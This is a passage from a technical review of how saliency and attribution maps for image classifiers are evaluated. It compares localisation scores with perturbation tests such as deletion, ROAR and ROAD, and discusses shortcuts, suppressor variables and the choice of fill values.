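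A fairer test for single maps would rank the methods separately on each picture and then compare the rankings. Neither study reports such a comparison. The pointing game would suit this test poorly because it has only two outcomes, and in the ImageNet study by Vandersmissen and Oramas, at least 80% of every method's maps were hits.

### How often do the two families disagree?

None of the six comparisons reports a rank correlation between the methods' average localisation and perturbation scores, so the last column below comes from the published averages.

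| Study | Methods | Same winner in both families? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, electrocardiograms | 11 | Yes | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Kuturin and colleagues, AI-edited photographs | 14 | Yes for RMA and the pointing game, no for pixel average precision | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Vandersmissen and Oramas, ImageNet | 8 | Yes, for the pointing game and ROAD | 0.38 |
| Gaya-Morey and colleagues, videos | 8 to 10 | For average IoU on two networks of three, never for the pointing game | −0.01 to 0.67 |
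| Nourelahi and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | Two methods in the top three on every score | Averages not in a usable form |
| Bommer and colleagues, climate | 9 or 10 | No | Averages not in a usable form |

Complete reversals are rare in these studies. A method that does well on one kind of score usually does at least fairly well on the other, and the top method is often the same. However, the top method can still be a bad choice. In the colonoscopy study *endoExplain*, the map that overlapped the lesions best failed the deletion test.

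However, the correlations are imprecise. A rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level with eight methods, and about 0.54 with 14. These thresholds are too low, because many of the methods are closely related and tend to score alike. The ImageNet correlation of 0.38 is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

The six studies don't show how often the two kinds of score disagree for attribution maps in general. Researchers can compute both only where masks exist, which favours tasks with a compact object or lesion. Some researchers may have published because the scores disagreed, and others to recommend a method that did well on every measure. Agreement between the scores doesn't prove that the maps are right, since both kinds may reward the same irrelevant property, such as smoothness.

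Fewer studies compare models, and in those the two kinds of score seem to agree less. In the brain tumour study, the bird study and the comparison of adversarially trained networks, which model had the better maps depended on the score used. But in all three, at least some of that disagreement could come from how quickly each network loses confidence when its input is altered, regardless of the map.

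## Does a gap mean that the model relies on something outside the marked region?

If most of a map's relevance lies outside the mask, and deleting the regions with the highest relevance makes the target score collapse, the obvious explanation is that the model uses something outside the mask, perhaps a shortcut. It is weaker evidence of this if the map overlaps the mask but deleting its highest-relevance regions changes the score little, because the cause may be redundancy within the object.

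### Accurate maps of models that use a shortcut

If a share q of the target score comes from outside the mask, and every contribution is positive, then a map whose relevances match the contributions has

RMA = 1 − q.

In the nine-patch example, the snow supplied half of Model 1's score, so the accurate map had an RMA of about 0.50. If a network got 90% of its score from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate map would have an RMA of 0.10. Any map with a higher RMA would understate the stamp's contribution.

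Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call a model plausible if it works as people expect, for example by looking at the object it names. For a plausible model, a faithful map gets a high localisation score and an unfaithful one gets a low score. For an implausible model, a faithful map gets a low score, and an unfaithful one could get any score. A low score can therefore mean that the map is unfaithful, that the model is implausible, or both. Wang and Wang argue that the mismatch is due to the model and that the purpose of an explanation is to expose it. That is right if the map is faithful, but with a real network nobody knows in advance whether it is.

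Wang and Wang used a model simple enough for the correct map to be known. It classifies handwritten digits, and each digit's logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. They drew a box around each digit. The pixel with the largest contribution was inside the box every time, which gives 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to all ten logits. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%, even though the map still gave each pixel's exact contribution to the logits.

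The corner pixel raises all ten logits by the same amount, so, unlike a typical shortcut, it can't affect which digit the model predicts. Suppose the logits for "7" and "1" are 5 and 3, and the other digits are negligible. The probability of "7" is 0.88. If the corner adds 10 to both logits, they become 15 and 13, and the probability is still 0.88. Deleting the corner pixel would therefore lower the logit for "7" by 10 without changing its probability. So whether the model "relies on" the corner depends on the target score, and a developer couldn't improve the model's decisions by removing the corner's effect.

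Wang and Wang also experimented with networks that have random weights, which are implausible models in a stronger sense. They altered ImageNet photographs, too slightly for people to notice, to raise each network's score for the correct label. An untrained VGG-16 classified 0.1% of the original photographs correctly and 99.96% of the altered ones. This network never learned what a dog looks like, so a faithful map of it need not highlight the dog. Its Grad-CAM maps looked much less sensible than those of a trained VGG-16. Wang and Wang suggest that the maps may be faithful to an odd model, though Grad-CAM might also work badly on an untrained network.

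### The brain tumour dataset

Akter and colleagues used 3,064 MRI slices that have a known shortcut. They cite Wallis and Buvat (2022), who showed that the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) mentions Wallis and Buvat's proposed explanation that radiologists had selected the two-dimensional slices, so their judgement had become part of the data. For instance, a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour also shows the anatomy at the base of the brain, and a network could learn to recognise that anatomy instead of the tumour.

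Akter and colleagues' results for pituitary tumours look like what such a shortcut would produce. These are the figures for their network with ordinary training, with gliomas for comparison:

| | Glioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.78% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 24.98% | 7.13% |
| RMA | 10.45% | 3.21% |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.91 |
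| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The maps for pituitary tumours rarely mark the tumour, but deleting the regions they do mark destroys the prediction. From the first five rows alone, we might conclude that the network uses the surrounding anatomy.

The insertion score makes that conclusion doubtful. It is much lower for pituitary tumours, which suggests that the network gives this label a low probability whenever much of the slice is missing. In that case, almost any map would score well on deletion and IROF. Also, if the tumours cover about 3% of the slice, a uniform map would have the same RMA. Akter and colleagues say that their results do not establish whether features outside the tumour contribute to the predictions. So although the dataset has a documented shortcut, the gap doesn't show that this network uses it.

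A more direct test is to hide a region and see whether the network still gets the right answer. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) did this for a larger four-class collection that includes the same slices. Blanking everything outside the brain lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Blanking the brain itself lowered it to between 25.8% and 40.3%, where guessing would give 25%. These networks therefore made little use of the area around the brain. But they could still be using the shortcut that Wallis and Buvat described, since the healthy anatomy lies inside the brain along with the tumour. Testing for that would require hiding the tumour alone.

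The same study found that a simple classifier could use the networks' internal features to tell which of two source datasets a tumour image came from. Its accuracy was 82.3% to 86.4%, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the larger source. The features therefore contain information about the source, but the networks don't necessarily use it to identify tumours.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found an even stronger cue in public brain tumour data, where the task was to tell images with a tumour from images without one. A model that saw only the file size, the pixel dimensions and the tables that control JPEG compression scored 0.959, while the best image network scored 0.989 and a ResNet-50 scored 0.967. The image networks never see the file header, but acquisition and compression also leave traces in the pixels. The paper notes that the two kinds of model have similar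 information available but need not work in the same way.

Compression leaves these traces on the tumour as well as the background. A network could use the traces on the tumour, and an accurate map of that network could then have a high RMA. A localisation score can at best detect shortcuts outside the mask, so a small gap, or none, doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also rely on a region that carries no information about the label by itself. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. Suppose the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, and the disease adds 3. A woman with the disease then has a level of 13 and a healthy man has 14, so the marker alone can't separate the sick from the healthy. If a model subtracts the normal level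 for the patient's sex, it gets 3 for the woman and 0 for the man. When the disease is equally common in both sexes, a patient's sex alone gives no information about whether they are ill, but the best model still needs it. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the idea to two inputs:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

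Here s is the signal that determines the label, and d is unrelated noise. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals s. In a scan, x₁ might be the brightness of a lesion, x₂ the brightness of healthy tissue nearby, and d a scanner setting that affects both. The mask would contain only x₁.

We can work out what a perturbation test would find when s = 1 and the replacement value is 0:

| d | x₁ | x₂ | Target score | After removing x₁ | After removing x₂ |
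|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the second row, removing x₂ lowers the target score by 2, while removing x₁ raises it by 1. A map that ranks x₂ first will therefore have the better AOPC but fail the pointing game. A shortcut produces the same gap, and here too the model depends on something outside the mask. But the usual fix for a shortcut, stopping the model from using the outside region, would make this model worse, because it would be left with s + d and could no longer remove the noise.

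Common attribution methods give x₂ a substantial share of the credit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that gradient methods and LRP reduce to the weights when the model is linear. The weights here are 1 and −1, so a map of their magnitudes has an RMA of 0.5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses two perturbation-based methods on a similar two-feature problem. One is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model does. Both methods give more importance to the informative feature, but also give some to the suppressor when the two features are positively correlated.

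The 2023 paper also describes an alternative for linear models that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)).

In the example, f(x) = s. If s and d are independent, the covariance is the variance of s for x₁ and zero for x₂, so the suppressor x₂ gets zero attribution.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the map is for. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats it as a fault when a method gives importance to a feature unrelated to the label. But if faithfulness means reflecting what the output depends on, x₂ should get a nonzero score, because the output changes by exactly as much as x₂ does. A map that gives x₂ zero describes which inputs carry information about the label, which is a fact about the data and not about how the model uses them. Both facts are useful to someone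 looking for a shortcut, as long as they don't confuse the two. This distinction also explains how Wang and Wang can use a linear model as a standard for faithfulness, while *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses one to refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. The weights show how the output is computed, but a large weight doesn't mean that the feature predicts the label.

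A developer can separate some of these cases by training a new classifier on the outside region alone. If the new classifier does no better than chance, but altering that region changes the original model's output, the region is probably a suppressor or matters only in combination with the object. If the new classifier does well, the region could serve as a shortcut. The developer still has to check whether the original model's output changes when the outside region does, because a network may leave available information unused, as with the file headers.

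### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues tried to define in advance what the model should use. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 rendered pictures of simple shapes on a plain grey surface, with several questions about each. A short program generates each question, and running that program on the scene's description gives the answer and identifies the object concerned. The outline of that object becomes the mask, so no annotator has to guess which region matters. Since the mask depends on the question, a map can't do well just by highlighting whatever is in the picture.

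The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The table shows average scores for the correct answers. The last column uses a mask of all the objects in the scene, so the relevance outside the mask is on the background.

| Method | RMA, target object | RRA, target object | RMA, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
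| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP put 85% of its relevance on the right object, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. Its RMA on the target object rose to 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network may be giving weight to more than one object, in which case some of the relevance on the wrong objects would be correct.

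In their check with questions about colour, LRP's RMA was almost the same. This is reassuring but somewhat circular, because the evidence about which regions the network uses comes from the same maps that the benchmark is meant to evaluate. A method that always marked the object named in the question would pass the check whatever the network did. *Do Explanations Explain?* makes the more general objection that such scenes give only partial control, because a network trained on them may not learn the intended features.

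The network could rely on shadows outside the masks, which Arras and colleagues kept because they wanted realistic lighting. The lighting could cause a second problem because it varies from scene to scene. The brightness of the grey surface therefore gives information about the light, but not about the colour of any object. A network could use the surface to correct for the light, which would make the "uninformative" background a suppressor. Relevance on the background would then be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

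The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and chose the best one using the same masks and questions that they used for the results. For Integrated Gradients, the best baseline was the average colour of the dataset. With a black baseline, its RMA and RRA were both only 0.27. Part of the improvement comes from the formula, which gives no relevance to a pixel that matches the baseline. The average colour is close to the grey of the surface, so the background gets almost no relevance whatever the network does. With the settings that its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad's RMA would have been at least 0.10 lower. Someone explaining a real classifier has no such masks to tune on, so they might not choose the best variant.

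### Why the rankings contradict other tests

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, and by retraining it on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. On CLEVR-XAI the order was nearly reversed. Grad-CAM came last, and Guided Grad-CAM had an RMA of 0.58, the same as Guided Backpropagation.

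The results also conflict with a retraining test by Hooker and colleagues (2018), in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random maps. Earlier work had found that maps from LRP and Guided Backpropagation hardly depend on a network's higher layers.

Arras and colleagues think the earlier tests are at fault. Randomising or retraining changes the network, so they consider these tests too far removed from the prediction the map was meant to explain. They suspect the problem with higher layers may become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer one.

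Their explanation is plausible for retraining, which produces a different network that may rely on different features. It is less convincing for randomised weights. If a map stays the same after the weights are randomised, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned, however well it matches a mask. Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, and these scenes contain little to reconstruct except the objects.

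Reconstruction can't fully explain Guided Backpropagation's maps, though. The method put 0.58 of its relevance on the target object and 0.72 on all objects together, so about 80% of the relevance on objects fell on the target. Reconstruction alone would have spread it over three to ten objects. Arras and colleagues point out that the question changes how the network processes the picture internally, so different questions give different maps. In an ordinary classifier, most layers process the picture in the same way whichever label is being explained, and maps for different labels can look alike. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be informative about their network but much less so about the classifiers in the earlier tests.

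If so, the ranking on CLEVR-XAI is a poor guide to which method to use on photographs or scans. Grad-CAM's results also suggest this. It had the worst scores on CLEVR-XAI, partly because its maps are too coarse for small objects, but it was among the best methods in the ImageNet study by Nourelahi and colleagues and came first on every score in the electrocardiogram study.

### Grids of photographs

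Rao and colleagues used real photographs and limited which parts of the input the network could use. They built on the Grid Pointing Game, an existing test that places four ImageNet photographs with different labels in a two-by-two grid. The network must have classified each photograph separately with at least 99% confidence. The score for a label is the share of positive relevance that lies in the photograph with that label. This is RMA with a quarter of the grid as the mask, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

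This test needs no annotated outlines, and it doesn't penalise a map for marking context within the right photograph. If a network recognises a husky by the snow, the map can mark the snow without penalty because it is in the same cell as the husky. But the network can still use the other three cells. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the logit for the other breed, and an occlusion map marked both animals. The test counts the marks outside the target cell as an error, although they may correctly show what the network used.

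Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull. They passed each photograph through the network separately and gave each its own classification step, so the other three could not affect the score for its label. They also put two photographs with the same label in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark everything typical of a label whether or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM did well on the original game, but in DiFull it marked both corners even though only one was connected to the score. It averages the gradients over the whole grid, which loses the information about where they were. RISE did poorly on both tests. Occlusion did well on DiFull, since covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, but this is an easy test for them because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero.

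On the original game, the same gradient-based methods did poorly at the level of input pixels. Their positive relevance was almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. A further experiment suggests that this was due to noise in the maps rather than the network using the other photographs. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients, letting positive and negative values at neighbouring pixels cancel out. On a VGG-11 network, the heavily blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM's. Blurring a map doesn't change the network, so much of the relevance outside the right photograph must have been fine-grained noise. Such noise can lower a localisation score even when the network ignores everything outside the mask.

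DiFull doesn't test where the relevance lies within a photograph, so a map that marked only the sky above the husky would get a perfect score. The test also requires a modified network. *Do Explanations Explain?* leaves the network unmodified and constructs an image in which the evidence is known. Starting from random noise, the researchers adjust one patch until it raises the score for label A. They then adjust a second patch until it raises the score for label B but leaves the score for A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. Because the second patch has no measured effect on the score for A, any relevance that a map for A assigns to it is an error. However, an attribution method that works on two artificial patches in noise may still fail on a photograph.

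## How much of the gap comes from the perturbation test?

A map that marks exactly the part of the object the model uses will score high on localisation, but it can still get a low perturbation score (AOPC) if the model reacts oddly to the altered pictures. The two scores then disagree even though nothing is wrong with the map or the model.

Localisation scores use the unaltered picture, so changing the replacement value in the perturbation test doesn't affect them. If the gap between the two kinds of score shrinks when we fill the removed patches with a blur instead of black, part of the gap came from the choice of filling, because the map, the mask and the model are the same.

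### What can go wrong when we remove pixels

A network needs a value for every pixel, so the test has to replace the pixels it removes. The network then processes the replacements like any other part of the picture. A black square adds four sharp edges, which the network may treat as evidence for another label. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, feared that a classifier would call an oval region a balloon.

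The filling can also fail to hide what was there. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that giving every pixel along an edge the dataset's mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it.

Even a filling that avoids both problems produces an off-distribution input, one unlike the pictures in the training data. The network wasn't trained on half-blank photographs, so its output on them may be erratic. A fall in the target score may therefore come partly from lost evidence and partly from the unfamiliar input, and AOPC measures only the combined effect.

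*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared replacement values by how much information they removed and how far they moved pictures from ordinary ones. The values that removed information most effectively also pushed pictures off-distribution fastest. The paper used the fall in the average logit as a sign of lost information, which is imperfect because unfamiliarity can lower the logit too. Filling the gaps with plausible content from an inpainting model did not solve the problem. Insertion starts from an off-distribution canvas, so it favours maps whose first few patches make the picture familiar to the network again, and these may not be the patches that mattered most in the original picture.

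The outline of the removed area can also reveal the label, as a black silhouette of a dog would. To test how much these outlines reveal, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class using only a record of which pixels each map would remove, without any colours. These records carried almost as much information about the class as the altered pictures did. When every removed pixel has the same fixed colour, a network can usually detect which pixels are missing, so it can use the outline. This probably matters most for networks retrained on altered pictures, because they can learn to predict the class from the outlines.

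### Four ways of removing a patch from a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much the filling can matter. They trained a vision transformer to sort 3D breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven attribution methods, five of which explain a particular class. The other two use only the attention weights and give the same map for every class.

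For the five class-specific methods, they computed the deletion AUC on 116 test scans with four ways of removing a patch. The first two filled the patch with black or white, using values outside the range of any test scan. The third filled it with the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill value. In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch receives information from the others through attention, and masking excludes the removed patches from this exchange so that they have no effect on the computation.

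The table shows four of the five methods. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

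With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176.

The scores are averages over three classes, so a network that gave the same output for every altered scan would score exactly 1/3, because the three probabilities sum to one. The random order scored 0.355, which suggests that a few black patches anywhere in the scan were enough to destroy the prediction, after which the order of removal hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues also blame strong off-distribution effects. The best method's lead over random was 0.077 with white patches and 0.153 with minimum-intensity ones, so most of the damage seems to come from values that never occur in a real scan.

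Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white and minimum-intensity patches, and the two tied with attention masking. This change in order is weak evidence for Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed. The two methods were the top two every time, never more than 0.01 apart, and their 95% confidence intervals always overlapped. The removal method did greatly change how clearly the test distinguished a good map from a random one.

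Most of the class-specific methods in the study marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.417 for HiResCAM with attention masking. This comparison is rough, because Poolpol and colleagues judged localisation by eye and the deletion scores also cover scans without a lesion.

The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57, and it recognised only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should reflect the model's reasoning however good or bad the model is, but they acknowledge that the ranking of methods may not carry over to a stronger network. Attention masking is also limited to transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing is still unlike the scans in the training data.

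### Does the filling change which method wins?

Tomsett and colleagues found a clearer change in which method scored best. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and replaced up to 100 pixels in each of 10,000 test pictures. When they used the dataset's mean colour, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, had the best AOPC. When they used random colours, DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had the best AOPC.

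Reversing the order of removal had a larger effect. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input scored worst, while deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector that ignores the network scored best. Both assign little relevance to flat areas of colour, so these areas are removed early, and replacing them with the mean colour removes little that the network needs.

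Negative relevance also contributes to the poor result for gradient × input. The least relevant pixels on its maps are those that count most strongly against the class, so removing them first should raise the target score. But the network's confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the pictures, so the score could hardly rise. On the 1,600 pictures where confidence was 80% or less, the methods with negative relevances did better than removing pixels in random order.

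The results in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* seem more reassuring. The study computed several scores on ImageNet, filling the perturbed pixels with a constant colour, a blur or random values. Versions of the same score that differed only in the filling had rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.92. For deletion with the most relevant pixels first, the range was 0.75 to 0.87. The study concludes that the versions are largely redundant and recommends choosing one suitable filling at the start.

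These correlations are calculated across pictures, however, so they don't show whether the ranking of methods stays the same. They are high if a method scores well on the same pictures with a constant colour as with a blur. Suppose that deletion AUCs range from 0.1 to 0.6 across pictures, and that method A beats method B by 0.02 on every picture when the filling is grey but loses by 0.02 when it is a blur. The correlation for each method is close to 1, even though the better method changes with the filling.

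Someone choosing a method needs to know whether changing the filling changes how the average scores rank the methods. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested this on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with black, white and two kinds of random filling, using Kendall's rank correlation to measure agreement. For pixel flipping, which removes individual pixels, the correlation between some pairs of fillings was below 0.2, meaning that they put fewer than 60% of pairs of methods in the same order, where chance would give 50%. For selectivity, which removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the correlation was always above 0.85, so more than 92% of pairs kept their order. A likely reason is that a solid patch hides what was there whatever its colour, while scattered white pixels and scattered black pixels disturb a picture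 differently.

But a stable score can still be wrong. Stassin and colleagues also tested random maps, and on a ResNet-50 both pixel flipping and selectivity ranked them well. None of the faithfulness scores they tested ranked all three of their uninformative maps (random values, edges and a central blob) poorly on every network and dataset.

### Retraining the network

One remedy is to retrain the network on altered pictures, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The retraining test of Hooker and colleagues is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The procedure is:

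1. Make a map for every picture in the dataset.
2. Replace the most relevant share of the pixels in each picture.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the picture could not supply. The researchers trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, so comparing eight methods at five shares would take 200 training runs.

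A test of this idea used artificial data, with the inputs ranked so that the informative ones were removed last. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and removal reached the informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, even though only uninformative inputs had been removed by then.

The main objection to ROAR, which Arras and colleagues share, is that it tests a different model. In the example of the wolf in the snow, the snow supplies half of the target score, so an accurate map ranks it first. ROAR removes the snow from every picture and trains a new network, which may learn to recognise wolves by their ears and muzzles and be just as accurate as the old one. The map would then score poorly, although it was right about the original network. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* leaves ROAR out of its benchmark for this reason,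 arguing that it shows where the information in the data lies rather than what a given model uses. The study adds that the retrained network can still learn from the shape and position of the removed area.

An unchanged accuracy is also hard to interpret. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when several inputs are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. The maps may have been poor, or the scattered remaining pixels may have been enough for a new network. Finally, as Tomsett and colleagues note, ROAR only evaluates an attribution method as a whole. It gives no score for a single map, so it can't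 show a developer why one map did well on localisation and badly on AOPC.

### Improving the filling

ROAD, which Vandersmissen and Oramas used on ImageNet, can keep the original network because it fills removed pixels with an average of their neighbours plus some noise, which blends into the picture. Researchers have to choose the amount of noise, and Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) report in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that ROAD's results became all-or-nothing unless they tuned the noise carefully. Their study introduces LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 scores to 17 attribution methods.

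*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; machine learning workshop, 2026) raises a more serious objection, finding that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry maps. With ROAD, this might happen because it fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours. That restores most of what was lost when the removed pixels are scattered, but not in the middle of a solid block, where pixels have no intact neighbours. This may be why blurring the SmoothGrad maps in Vandersmissen and Oramas's study improved their ROAD score so much. Smoothing had a similar effect on ROAR scores in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where it brought one method level with the best.

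*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* applies the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a map doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about the network, and a test that rewards blurring looks suspect. But blurring can also remove noise, so rewarding it doesn't prove that the test is flawed. If the relevances of neighbouring pixels are noisy estimates of the same quantity, their average is a better estimate than any one of them.

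LATEC's results fit the objection. On images, the six methods with coarse maps (Grad-CAM, two of its relatives and three methods based on attention) took the top six places on ROAD. DeepLIFT, whose maps are much finer, came second of 17 on deletion but 14th on ROAD. Either ROAD unfairly favours coarse maps or deletion favours fine ones, and we can't tell which from the rankings alone.

Another approach is to choose the filling that disrupts the model least. In *DocXEval*, an October 2026 study of models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of each document at random, measured how much worse the models did, and chose the fillings that did the least harm, such as the mean colour for images. They reason that every filling removes information, so extra harm is more likely to come from unfamiliarity. But some fillings remove less information than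 others, and a filling that hid nothing would do no harm. The trade-off in *Back to the Baseline* suggests this rule will tend to select fillings that leave evidence behind.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested and compares the effect with that of randomly deleting an equal amount. It also mentions two other recent tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, which are designed to be robust to off-distribution inputs. A regenerated input should look more natural than one with a grey patch, but the result then depends on the generator, which may change more than the researcher intended.

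Even with a better filling, the model's initial confidence still affects the deletion score, which made comparisons between networks in earlier studies hard to interpret. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore groups detections by their strength before deletion and compares deletion AUCs from two kinds of scene only within each group. Any remaining difference is less likely to be due to weaker detections in one kind of scene. Dividing by the starting value would be simpler, but the study found the result unstable when the detector couldn't reliably find the pedestrian again.

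### How far perturbation scores agree with one another

If the test contributes a lot to the gap, perturbation scores should disagree with each other as well as with localisation scores. Tomsett and colleagues compared AOPC with a score computed by removing one pixel at a time and correlating the fall in the target score with the pixel's relevance. Across pictures, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method.

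They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether AOPC ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. Alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and they cite 0.65 as a common minimum for reliability. The highest value for any of their scores was 0.48, with the edge detector included, which AOPC consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37 when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and 0.13 when they were filled with random colours. Some of the variation between pictures may be real, since a method can suit one picture better than another, but the difference between 0.37 and 0.13 comes only from the choice of fill.

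LATEC covers far more scores, 11 of them for faithfulness. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less across scores than random ranks would. They did in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority of cases for three methods based on Shapley values. These results also include scores for the stability and simplicity of maps. When only faithfulness scores were considered, they never agreed significantly about occlusion. But with only 11 ranks, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores disagree.

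On images, occlusion ranked third of 17 on region perturbation, the procedure behind AOPC, and fifth on IROF, but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues explain that occlusion assigns relevance to whole regions, which suits tests that remove regions. Tests that remove pixels in small batches also depend on the order of pixels within a region, and occlusion provides little information about that order.

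ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with those of deletion and pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues attribute this to ROAD's correction for off-distribution inputs, though a bias towards blurry maps could also cause it.

The scores in LATEC differ in how they fill in removed pixels as well as in their formulas. On photographs, pixel flipping used black, region perturbation used random values, IROF used the mean colour and ROAD used neighbouring pixels. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of filling.

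*DocXEval* gives some support to this idea, because nearly all its scores replaced the same units (whole words and image patches) with the same fillings. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on four models and eight datasets. AOPC correlated strongly with sufficiency, the area between the two deletion curves, and two scores that correlate relevance with the fall in the target score. Some of this agreement is built in, since AOPC and the area between the curves share a curve.

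Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with AOPC or any of the other faithfulness scores. Infidelity adds noise instead of using the common fillings, and it gave nearly every method almost the same value. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test that a map fails if the target score moves the wrong way even once, and almost every map failed. A score that barely distinguishes between methods can't correlate with the others, so we can learn little from these two results about whether the maps were faithful.

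Documents differ from photographs in many ways, so the fillings may not be the only reason for the better agreement in *DocXEval*. A filling can also introduce the same errors into every score that uses it.

### Repeating the test with another filling

A gap between localisation and perturbation scores therefore means little unless it persists when we change how we remove pixels. In the breast MRI study, HiResCAM appeared to fail the deletion test because of the black patches used to remove pixels. It marked the lesion in the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, but with black patches its deletion AUC was no better than that of a random order. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the map looked right but had nothing to do with the model's decisions. With attention masking, HiResCAM did better than random, scoring 0.417 against 0.512, and the confidence intervals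 did not overlap.

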